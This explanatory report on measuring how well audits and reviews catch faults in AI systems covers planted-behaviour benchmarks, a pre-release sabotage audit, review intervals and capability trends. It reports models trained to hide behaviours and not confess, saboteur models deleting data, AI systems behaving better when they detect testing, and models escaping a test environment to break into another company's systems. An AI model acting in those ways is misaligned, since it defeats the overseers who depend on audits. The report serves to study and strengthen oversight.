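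AuditBench, the test set that Sheshadri and colleagues released, is much broader, with 14 behaviours including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which has a second AI write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

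Success rates differed widely from these averages depending on the behaviour and how the researchers planted it. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found a concealed concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a test designer could more than double an auditor's score by choosing an easier way to plant them.

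The scoring was also lenient, because the investigator made ten predictions about each model and succeeded if any one was right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the test could not measure false alarms on clean models.

Shenoy and colleagues later reached 59% on AuditBench with an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. The next-best tool in their comparison reached 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool had already reached 58%, so the improvement may be very small.

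### A test of Anthropic's pre-release audit

Most of these experiments test tools, but Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested something closer to an actual oversight process, the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each audit. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to classify the five models.

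The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each benign model one below 50%. Guessing would get all five right only one time in 32. But catching three saboteurs out of three only supports a detection rate above about 37%, and raising no false alarms on two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

The automated agent did much worse on its own. Its summary and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but these got lost when it summarised thousands of conversations, many showing milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

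Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, which made them easier to catch. But the test was also harder than usual because even the benign models misbehaved more than the company's released models. Treutlein and colleagues write that the automated agent would have succeeded alone if it had been comparing the saboteurs with a released model.

### How many planted faults a claim needs

An auditor with a true detection rate of 86% would find all 20 planted faults in a test about 5% of the time. A perfect score on 20 faults therefore supports the claim that the auditor's detection rate is probably above 86%, but not that it is close to 100%. The table gives the number of faults needed to support other claims with 95% confidence.

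| Claim about the detection rate | Faults needed if the auditor finds all of them | Faults needed if the auditor misses one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The designer has to decide how many faults to plant before the test begins, because adding faults until the score looks good will overstate the auditor's ability. Estimating a middling detection rate takes more faults than showing that a high one exceeds some minimum. If the true rate is about 60%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 90 faults.

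These numbers apply separately to each type of fault. A test with 60 faults spread evenly over 12 types has only five of each, and finding all five supports only a claim that the auditor catches at least about 55% of faults of that type. It is usually better to test just the few most harmful types, with more faults of each.

By the same arithmetic, an auditor needs to examine 59 clean cases without raising a false alarm to claim a false-alarm rate below 5%. The climate-policy tool's reported false-alarm rate of 9% came from one false alarm among 11 assumptions, so the 95% interval runs from below 1% to about 41%.

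Testing an auditor again on the same fault adds less information than testing it on a new fault. In the clinical test, six runs gave little more information than two would have, because the AI auditor found the reversed effect of age in all three runs on one model and missed the reversed effect of a visual-spatial disorder in all three runs on another.

AuditBench has the same problem on a larger scale. It has 16 runs on each of 56 models, which gives 896 results for each set of tools. If all of these were independent, the 35.5% average would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the investigator either always or never found a given behaviour, there would be only 14 independent results, one for each behaviour, and the margin would be about 25 points. The real margin is somewhere in between, so small differences on this benchmark are not a good reason for an auditor to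 buy one tool over another.

### Why real faults may be harder to find

Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a model on one behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small, recognisable part of the model's internal activity, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge gradually during ordinary training. Anthropic also accepts that planted behaviours may not be representative of real ones. Some, such as putting chocolate in recipes, could be harder to find because they are so strange that few auditors would think to look for them.

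Low scores are often more informative than high ones. An auditor who misses crude, overt sabotage will probably miss subtle sabotage too, but one who catches it may still miss sabotage that looks like honest mistakes. Test designers can make high scores more convincing by copying faults from past incidents and planting each one in several ways.

Auditors may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The people looking for sabotage in research records knew that half the records contained it. In ordinary work, sabotage is presumably much rarer, and an auditor who expects to find nothing may stop looking sooner.

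A flag is also less likely to be correct when faults are rare. Suppose an auditor detects 80% of faulty systems and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If half of all systems are faulty, 89% of the flagged systems will be faulty. If only one in 100 is faulty, that figure falls to about 7%, even though the auditor's error rates are the same. An agency that sets its budget for follow-up investigations from a test with many planted faults will therefore underestimate how many of them will find no fault.

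Test material can also contain real faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their base model already had, so an investigator could report a real problem and get no credit for it. Someone should check reports of unplanted faults before counting them as false alarms.

A score also applies only to the combination of auditor, access and target that was tested. The climate-policy researchers found that every AI model they tried in their tool was good at catching bad evidence, but that false alarms varied from model to model. Replacing the model therefore requires a new test. A score can also go out of date when the systems under audit change.

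### Access, data and computing power

Auditors tend to ask for more access to a model, and companies tend to refuse because they want to protect trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues measured how much extra access helps compared with more data or more computing power. They trained small AI detectors to do three audit tasks and varied how much of the target model each detector could access, how many queries or conversations it could use, and how large the detector was.

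| Audit task | What helped most | What helped little |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | More queries and a larger detector, each reducing the error by up to 0.10 | More access, which reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Noticing that a developer has swapped in the model's answer to a different question | More access, which raised accuracy from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | A larger detector |
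| Detecting lies by a language model | Access to one layer of internal activity, which added 0.13 to accuracy | Further layers, which added 0.01 or less each |

Accuracy in the last two rows is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. These results are for particular detectors, and better methods might achieve more with the same resources.

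Unfairness between groups shows up in a model's outputs, so an inspector of hiring tools may learn more from thousands of extra test applications than from the software's internal calculations. But a developer who swaps answers can make each one look plausible, so an auditor who sees only the final answers cannot detect the swap.

When detecting lies, more training data could partly make up for less access to the model. A detector trained on 3,000 conversations without access to the model's internal activity scored 0.90 on average, slightly less than the 0.92 of a detector trained on 100 conversations with access to one internal layer. With both 3,000 conversations and one layer, the score was 0.98. These figures are for the kind of lie the detectors had trained on. With maximum data and full access, average accuracy fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on new kinds, and extra data sometimes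 reduced accuracy on the new kinds.

In other experiments too, the value of internal access depended on the case. *Pando* (2026) tested methods for predicting the behaviour of 720 specially trained models. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them questions worked at least as well as any method that examined their internal activity. On AuditBench, a tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Models confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Some auditors also ignored useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a text-completion tool, the investigator never used it.

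A copy of the model from before the suspect training can make a hidden fault much easier to find. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. Two standard auditing agents found the preference in only 13% to 37% of sessions. The researchers then trained a small add-on for the original model to imitate the altered one. The add-on had too little capacity to copy every difference, so it mostly copied the strongest one and exaggerated it. The same auditing agents then found the preference in 30% to 100% of sessions. This method requires access to the original model.

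Real investigators often get much less access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved. Tests of how far to trust such an investigation should put auditors under the same conditions, since a detection rate measured with full access would be too high.

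### Agreement between auditors

When planting faults is too expensive, overseers sometimes give two auditors the same evidence and compare their verdicts. The auditors should work separately, and their files should be identical. Otherwise, they may disagree only because one saw a document the other didn't.

Suppose two auditors each examine the same 100 hiring tools, of which 20 are unfair. Twelve of these discriminate by age, and eight by sex or race. Neither auditor tests for age discrimination, so both miss those 12 tools. Each flags seven of the other eight unfair tools, six of which are the same, and neither raises a false alarm. They agree on 98 of the 100 tools.

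Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because both auditors pass most tools. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Two auditors who each flagged seven tools at random would agree on about 87% of tools. These auditors beat that by 11 percentage points out of a possible 13, so their kappa is about 0.85. Many researchers would call that excellent, even though each auditor has found only seven of the 20 unfair tools, a detection rate of 35%.

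Real tests also show that repeated runs can agree and still miss flaws. The climate-policy tool reached the same decision in all three runs on 32 of 33 planted flaws, but missed about a quarter of them. In the clinical test, all three runs missed the reversed effect of the visual-spatial disorder, which a simple audit script found. Repeated runs of one AI model are especially likely to miss the same flaws. *DiscoveryAgent* reduced a related risk by using a model from OpenAI to look for corruptions that Anthropic's models had inserted.

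Disagreement between auditors is more informative because it sets a minimum on their error rate. If two auditors give opposite verdicts on 30 of 100 tools, one of them must be wrong each time, so they have made at least 30 errors in 200 verdicts, an average error rate of at least 15%. An overseer can calculate this minimum without knowing which tools are unfair, but can't tell from the verdicts how much higher the true rate is, because both auditors could be wrong about any of the 70 tools on which they agree.

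## Setting review intervals when AI capabilities change fast

A detection rate describes an auditor at the time of the test. Afterwards the auditor's staff and the AI systems both change, so the overseer needs a date for the next check.

A scheduled review can find a fault only if the fault is present during the review and the reviewers' tests can detect it. It will miss a fault that starts and ends between two reviews, such as a safety filter that staff switch off for a week. Shorter intervals help catch brief faults and end lasting ones sooner, but they don't help find faults that the tests don't cover, however often those faults occur.

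### How long a lasting fault survives

Suppose an overseer holds a review every T months, and each review has probability p of finding a particular fault. The fault stays in place until a review finds it.

The fault can arise at any point between two reviews, so the next review is on average half an interval away, or T/2. It takes 1/p reviews on average to find the fault. One of these is the review at T/2, and each of the remaining 1/p − 1 adds a full interval:

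**expected delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)**

| Interval between reviews | Chance that a review finds the fault | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 in 2 | 18 months |
| 12 months | 1 in 17 | 198 months |
| 60 months | 1 in 2 | 90 months |
| 1 month | 1 in 17 | 16.5 months |

New York's consumer department spotted about one in 17 of the problems that the Comptroller's auditors flagged. If yearly reviews caught faults at that rate, a fault would last more than 16 years on average, and ten reviews in a row would have a 55% chance of missing it. The department would need to repeat the whole exercise about once a month to do as well as a yearly review that catches half of all faults.

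The formula also applies to weaknesses in the overseer itself. With reviews every five years, the interval Australia adopted for its financial regulators, a weakness would last seven and a half years on average, even if each review had a 50% chance of finding it.

These delays end when a reviewer finds the fault. If the reviewers then take six months to publish and the company takes another six to fix it, an 18-month delay becomes 30 months.

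The formula assumes that reviews are independent, so that each one is a fresh chance to find the fault, but often they aren't. Suppose reviewers with a checklist always find the half of all faults that it covers and never find the rest. Their detection rate is 50%, so the formula gives a delay of 18 months for yearly reviews. In fact, the faults on the checklist last six months on average and the others last indefinitely. Monthly reviews with the same checklist would cut the six months to two weeks but still find none of the others. An overseer with this problem should improve the checklist before paying for more frequent reviews.

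An overseer can also use the formula in reverse to choose an interval. If D is the longest average delay that its funders will accept, then

**T = D ÷ (1/p − 1/2)**

To keep the average delay between a fault arising and a review catching it to 12 months, reviews that catch 80% of faults can be 16 months apart. Reviews that catch 50% must be eight months apart, and those that catch 25% about three and a half months apart. The detection rate should come from re-performance or planted faults, because an overseer that guesses will probably guess too high. The acceptable delay depends on the harm the fault causes. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects 200 people a month will reject 2,400 over 12 months, and the council can weigh that number against the cost of another inspection.

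### Systems that leave service before a review

The formula applies to faults that last. An AI system may be in service for less time than the interval between reviews, so the overseer may never review it. If a system is in service for six months and its launch date is unrelated to the review calendar, a yearly review has a 50% chance of falling within that period, and a five-yearly review has a 10% chance. If each review finds half of the faults, the overseer has a 25% chance of catching a fault in that system with yearly reviews and a 5% chance with five-yearly reviews.

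The most advanced models can follow each other even faster. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. A yearly review would have about a 21% chance of falling between two releases that close together. The chance of reviewing each model is higher in practice because companies usually keep an older model available after its successor appears, but many customers will already have stopped using the older model by the time of a late review.

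Some faults carry over from one model to the next because the company reuses its training methods, data or release approval procedures. Reviews on a fixed schedule suit these faults better, while faults specific to one model need a review tied to that model's release.

### Measuring how fast AI changes

To choose an interval, an overseer also needs to know how much AI capabilities will change before the next review. One widely used measure of capability is the time horizon, which METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is the length of task that a model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, and it indicates difficulty. The model usually works several times faster.

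To estimate an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them. The agent then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

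In January 2026, METR re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled about every 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Over the whole period since 2019, it doubled about every 196 days. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow between reviews if either rate continued.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Two years | Four years |
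|---|---|---|---|
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold | 2,300-fold |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold | 170-fold |

This calculation extrapolates a trend and is not a forecast. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, and 2,300 times that is about six years of full-time work. Nobody has tested a model on tasks that long, and growth may speed up or slow down long before then. Small errors in the doubling time also make a large difference over four years, with growth ranging from about 540-fold to about 13,000-fold across METR's interval. Using only models released since 2024, METR estimates an even shorter doubling time of 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year.

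METR's newer update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR included tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

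#### How far to trust the time horizon

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Many of those times are also rough. METR's enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

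The same proportional increase in time horizon can also mean different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sevenfold longer horizon does not mean that a model is seven times as dangerous or has seven times as many ways to fail.

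Epoch AI, a research group, also found that progress sped up on several measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Much of what regulators care about is hard to verify. For example, it is harder to score automatically whether a chatbot gives sound advice to a teenager in distress than whether a piece of code runs.

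The time horizon is therefore useful to an overseer mainly as a warning. If it has grown sevenfold since the last review, the reviewers should assume that their knowledge of what these models can do is out of date. But they can't work out from the time horizon how much to shorten the review cycle.

### Estimates from inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, three AI companies' internal data gave a mixed picture of the current pace.

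METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

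METR's estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't settle which analysis is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

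According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said in a November interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

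OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that AI agents working on their own completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in its researchers' real work in March 2026 and 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. Naam estimates that on real tasks, models succeed 80% of the time at work that takes a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The equivalent figure for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark was about four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Naam thinks this doesn't explain the whole gap, which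 seems right, since four hours is 15 times 16 minutes.

Overseers can still use these estimates to set review intervals. If Anthropic's models improve twice as fast as before, a reviewer who visited every 12 months would have to visit every six to find the same amount of change. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the interval would be four to about nine months. If Google DeepMind's October account was right, a reviewer there had no such reason to change the interval. An overseer that watches several companies may need a different interval for each, and should ask them all for internal measurements rather than rely on one company's pace.

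### How tests go stale

A review can take place on time and still miss more each year, because its tests were written for older models.

Models can reach the top of a test soon after it is expanded. METR's January update raised the number of tasks in its test from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. On 8 May, about 14 weeks after the update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

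A saturated test loses precision before it stops working altogether. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 failed so few tasks that its estimated time horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A model at the top of that range could do tasks more than 12 times as long as a model at the bottom, yet the test could barely distinguish them. A company with a test this saturated could truthfully tell a regulator that its new model scored about the same as the old one, even if the new model was much more capable.

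A test can also miss new kinds of failure. A checklist written when chatbots only produced text would not have covered a model leaving its test environment and breaking into another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Reviewers could still detect 90% of the failures on the old checklist while catching a smaller share of all serious failures.

The people or models under test may also change their behaviour. METR reports that AI systems typically detect when someone is testing them and behave better as a result. In its experiments on how much AI speeds up programmers, some developers declined to take part or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Their choices made AI look less useful than it was, and METR judged the method unreliable.

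Writing replacement tests still takes skilled people, and overseers can't yet count on AI to produce them as fast as AI progress makes the old ones obsolete. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful.

#### A worked example of falling coverage

Suppose a new set of tests covers 80% of the important kinds of failure, that this share halves every year, and that reviewers bring it back to 80% at each review. The halving is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate.

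| Time between renewals | Average coverage | Coverage just before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 58% | 40% |
| Five years | 22% | 2.5% |

If the overseer finds 60% of the faults its tests cover, it will find about 35% of all faults on the one-year cycle and 13% on the five-year cycle. If coverage halves every two years instead, average coverage is 68% on the one-year cycle and 38% on the five-year cycle. The advantage of the shorter cycle shrinks as the technology changes more slowly, and disappears if test coverage doesn't fall over time.

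The benefit comes from renewing the tests. If reviewers return every year with the same checklist, coverage keeps halving and falls to 2.5% after five years, however many reviews they have completed. An overseer should therefore record the dates of both its last review and the last update to its tests.

### The case against short cycles

Many oversight failures have nothing to do with how capable AI is. New York's misdirected complaints and the lapse of the Pentagon's council on responsible AI could both have happened with the software of ten years ago, and a safeguard that somebody forgot to switch on gives no protection however capable the model is.

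Ordinary failures are a good reason not to set every review interval by the time horizon. They need ordinary controls, such as test calls and inventories, done often enough to keep the delay in finding a failure acceptable. But greater capability can still make an ordinary failure more harmful. A missing safeguard that does little harm on a model that can't break into computers may be serious on one that can.

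On a fixed budget, more frequent reviews are also less thorough. Suppose a team catches 50% of faults in each yearly review. If it does two reviews a year with half the work in each, and its detection rate falls to 25%, the expected delay in finding a fault rises from 18 months to 21. If it instead does one review every two years with twice the work, and its detection rate rises to 100%, the delay falls to 12 months. More often, extra work brings diminishing returns. If doubling the work raises the detection rate only to 75%, the delay is 20 months, and the yearly review has the shortest delay of the three. An overseer should therefore find out how its detection rate changes with review time, perhaps by giving two teams different amounts of time to find the same planted faults.

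Deep reviews also take a lot of staff time on both sides. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and the full report ran to about 100 pages. Repeating it every quarter would fill 44 weeks of the year. Anthropic gave METR substantial time with the two researchers METR believed knew most about the subject. Reviewing a company too often can keep its best people from fixing the problems the last review found.

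These costs are a reason to avoid frequent full reviews, but a weaker reason to leave an overseer unexamined for years, because the overseer can run cheaper checks between full reviews.

### Event triggers

An event trigger is a stated event that starts a review whatever the calendar says. For an overseer of advanced AI, useful triggers include:

- a company finishes training a model that is clearly more capable than the last one the overseer examined
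- a company gives a model new tools or access, or starts using it for a different purpose
- a serious incident or near miss occurs, at that company or a similar one
- the newest model passes nearly every item in one of the overseer's tests
- the overseer takes on new duties, or loses the staff who did the last review

"Clearly more capable" needs a definition, or the company and the overseer will argue about it after every release. The overseer could define it by a score on a named benchmark, for example, and say who decides when the benchmark no longer works. Each trigger should also come with a deadline, so that outsiders can check whether the overseer met it. The overseer might commit to replacing a test within 60 days if a model passes 90% of its items.

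Anthropic's experience shows that people can disagree about whether an event has happened. The company publishes risk reports in which it uses evidence to argue how large the risks from its models are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company's August report that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

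METR published this on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models in question. By then Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models, one in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A trigger can lose much of its value if overseers take longer to decide whether it has been met than the company takes to build its next model. When the evidence is close to the threshold, the overseer could start the review before settling whether the threshold has been met.

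Triggers also depend on somebody reporting the event. If a company trains a model in private or does not report an incident, as happened when OpenAI's models interacted with RubyGems, the review may not start. A calendar date doesn't depend on reports, so the overseer should set both triggers and a date, and start the review at whichever comes first.

### Light checks between full reviews

If companies release major models every few months, a full review for each would exhaust everyone involved. An overseer can use a light check to decide whether a full review is necessary. It might rerun its automated tests on the new model, read the incident log, submit a dozen test complaints and ask what has changed since the last visit. METR typically needs only one or two weeks for a time horizon evaluation, but it still can't measure every model. After its update of 8 May 2026, METR's list of time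 horizons still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

Extending the delay formula shows how much light checks shorten the delay. Suppose a yearly full review finds a fault half the time, and light checks three, six and nine months after each full review find it 10% of the time each. Adding the light checks cuts the expected delay from 18 months to about 12. With four light checks a year and no full review, the expected delay would be 28.5 months.

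The calculation again assumes that the checks are independent. An automated test that misses a fault in March will probably miss the same fault in June, so the real saving is smaller. Varying the light checks would help. The overseer could try planted faults one quarter and re-perform a few recent decisions the next. The overseer should also state in advance which results will lead to a full review. Otherwise staff may explain away a worrying result because nobody has time for a full review.

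### Expiry dates on assurance claims

People keep citing a favourable finding long after the facts behind it have changed. The overseer can discourage this by putting an expiry date in the finding. A regulator might write: "In March 2027 this company's monitoring caught 54 of 60 planted faults. This finding expires on 30 September 2027, or earlier if the company releases a more capable model or replaces the monitoring system."

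An expired finding may still be true, but whoever uses it should know what happens once it expires. For example, a customer's contract might require a new test before the company can keep handling sensitive data.

An overseer can choose the date based on how fast coverage falls, as in the earlier example. If coverage starts at 80% and halves every year, it reaches 60% after about five months. An overseer that wants to vouch for at least 60% coverage should therefore renew the tests within five months or let the claim expire. For a stable hiring tool whose tests go out of date slowly, the interval under the same rule might be two years.

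A finding can also expire when a new model falls outside its scope, rather than on a fixed date. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that the company extended this assessment to future models, but only within a stated scope. A stated scope is more useful than an unlimited claim because readers can check whether a new model falls inside it, but someone has to make that check each time the company finishes a model.

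### Review cycles in the EU code and company frameworks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (July 2025) sets both regular deadlines and events that trigger reviews. A company that signs must have a framework describing how it manages severe risks, and reassess at least once a year whether it is adequate and whether staff follow it. The company must also update its report to the AI Office on each of its most capable models at least every six months. The reassessment and the update must come sooner if the company has good reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it sets in advance, such as a stage of training.

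AI companies' frameworks have used a mix of calendar time and technical change to set review intervals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have measured technical change by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

| Text | What the company repeats | When |
|---|---|---|
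| EU code, July 2025 | Assessment of its safety framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| EU code, July 2025 | Report on each of its most capable models | Every six months, with exceptions, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | At every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months |
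| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | Full capability assessment | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months' worth of other improvements |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Public risk report | Every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | At every sixfold rise in effective compute, and after every three months of further training |

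Six months is short by the standards of public reviews. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it would grow about 2.6-fold between one model report and the next, and 2,300-fold over the four years between most of the repeated reviews in Article 112 of the AI Act. But the schedules for model reports require companies to examine themselves. They don't set how often the AI Office must test a company's conclusions, or how often anyone must test the AI Office.

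The code lets a company skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools it can use have not changed, or if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month. The first exception avoids pointless paperwork, but a new test may reveal a fault that an unchanged model had all along. An overseer should therefore treat a better test as a reason for an update, even when the company has changed nothing.

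Under a rule based on effective compute, a company that trains larger models faster has to test them more often. But a model can also become more capable in ways that effective compute doesn't measure, for instance when developers give it better tools, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind paired the rule with a limit based on time or further training.

A company can also change its own framework, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it extended its interval from three months to six because it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may have been the right decision, since poor tests every three months can leave a fault in place for longer than good tests every six. To show that it was, Anthropic would need to publish the detection rate of its tests before and after the change.

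Anyone who relied on the research-automation section of Anthropic's February or August risk report had to wait two to three months for METR's review of it, in a cycle that lasts six months at most. METR (2026) published its review of the February section on 8 May and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR's review of the August section came out in November.

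## Checking an AI company's internal safety audit team

A risk report can only be as accurate as the company's knowledge of its own safeguards. If managers think a filter covers all traffic when it covers only most of it, they will repeat the mistake in every report. An internal safety audit team should find such mistakes before the company publishes them.

Engineers build the company's safeguards, policy staff set its risk policy, and the audit team checks whether the safeguards work. Suppose a company has a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The engineers write and maintain the filter. The policy staff decide which models need it and how many dangerous requests it may miss. The audit team sends test requests through every route that users have and records whether the filter blocks them. It also checks whether anyone would notice if the filter stopped working. Engineers can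 run the same tests, but they will tend to test the routes they remember building.

### The case for internal audit

Banks and other large companies have long had internal auditors who report to the board instead of to senior managers. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argues that such auditors could help AI developers by finding risk controls that don't work, giving directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and giving whistleblowers someone to approach.

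Schuett also accepts that internal audit slows work down, that managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad control. Managers can capture an audit team without putting pressure on its conclusions, because the company sets its budget, scope and access. For example, a team of four that is allowed to examine only released models will never test the accounts that contractors use, so it can honestly report good results every year even if those accounts are badly controlled.

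The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require internal audit teams to have an outside quality assessment at least once every five years. A qualified, independent assessor checks whether the team follows the standards, and normally also reviews its mandate, methods, audit plan, skills and contribution to how the company manages risk. The team may instead assess itself and have an independent assessor validate the result. The head of the team must also report the results of internal quality checks to the board at least once a year.

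AI companies could adopt this rule now, but it would not be enough. Five years is a long time in AI, and an assessor can confirm that a team follows the standards without learning what share of broken safeguards the team finds. An AI company's board should also ask for that share, measured by planting faults or re-testing safeguards.

### How to judge a team

The reviewer should first check who the team reports to. The board, or a committee of directors who don't run the company, should appoint the team's head and approve its budget. The reviewer should also look for a case where the team criticised a senior manager's project, and find out what happened to the finding and to the people who made it.

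An audit team's charter may give it the right to see everything, but the reviewer should test whether it can do so in practice. They could choose ten systems at random, ask the team to obtain the logs of each, and record how long that takes and who refuses. The team also needs access to contractors' platforms and unreleased models, which companies can easily forget because no customer uses them.

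The team should keep a list of safeguards, with the date someone last showed that each one worked. Each combination of safeguard and route needs its own entry, as in this invented extract.

| Safeguard | Route | Last shown to work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological filter | Public app | 3 November | Blocked 49 of 50 test requests |
| Biological filter | Developer interface | 3 November | Blocked 50 of 50 |
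| Biological filter | Contractor platform | Never | None |
| Log of blocked requests | Contractor platform | Never | None |

A list with one line for "biological filter" would show the date 3 November and hide the problem.

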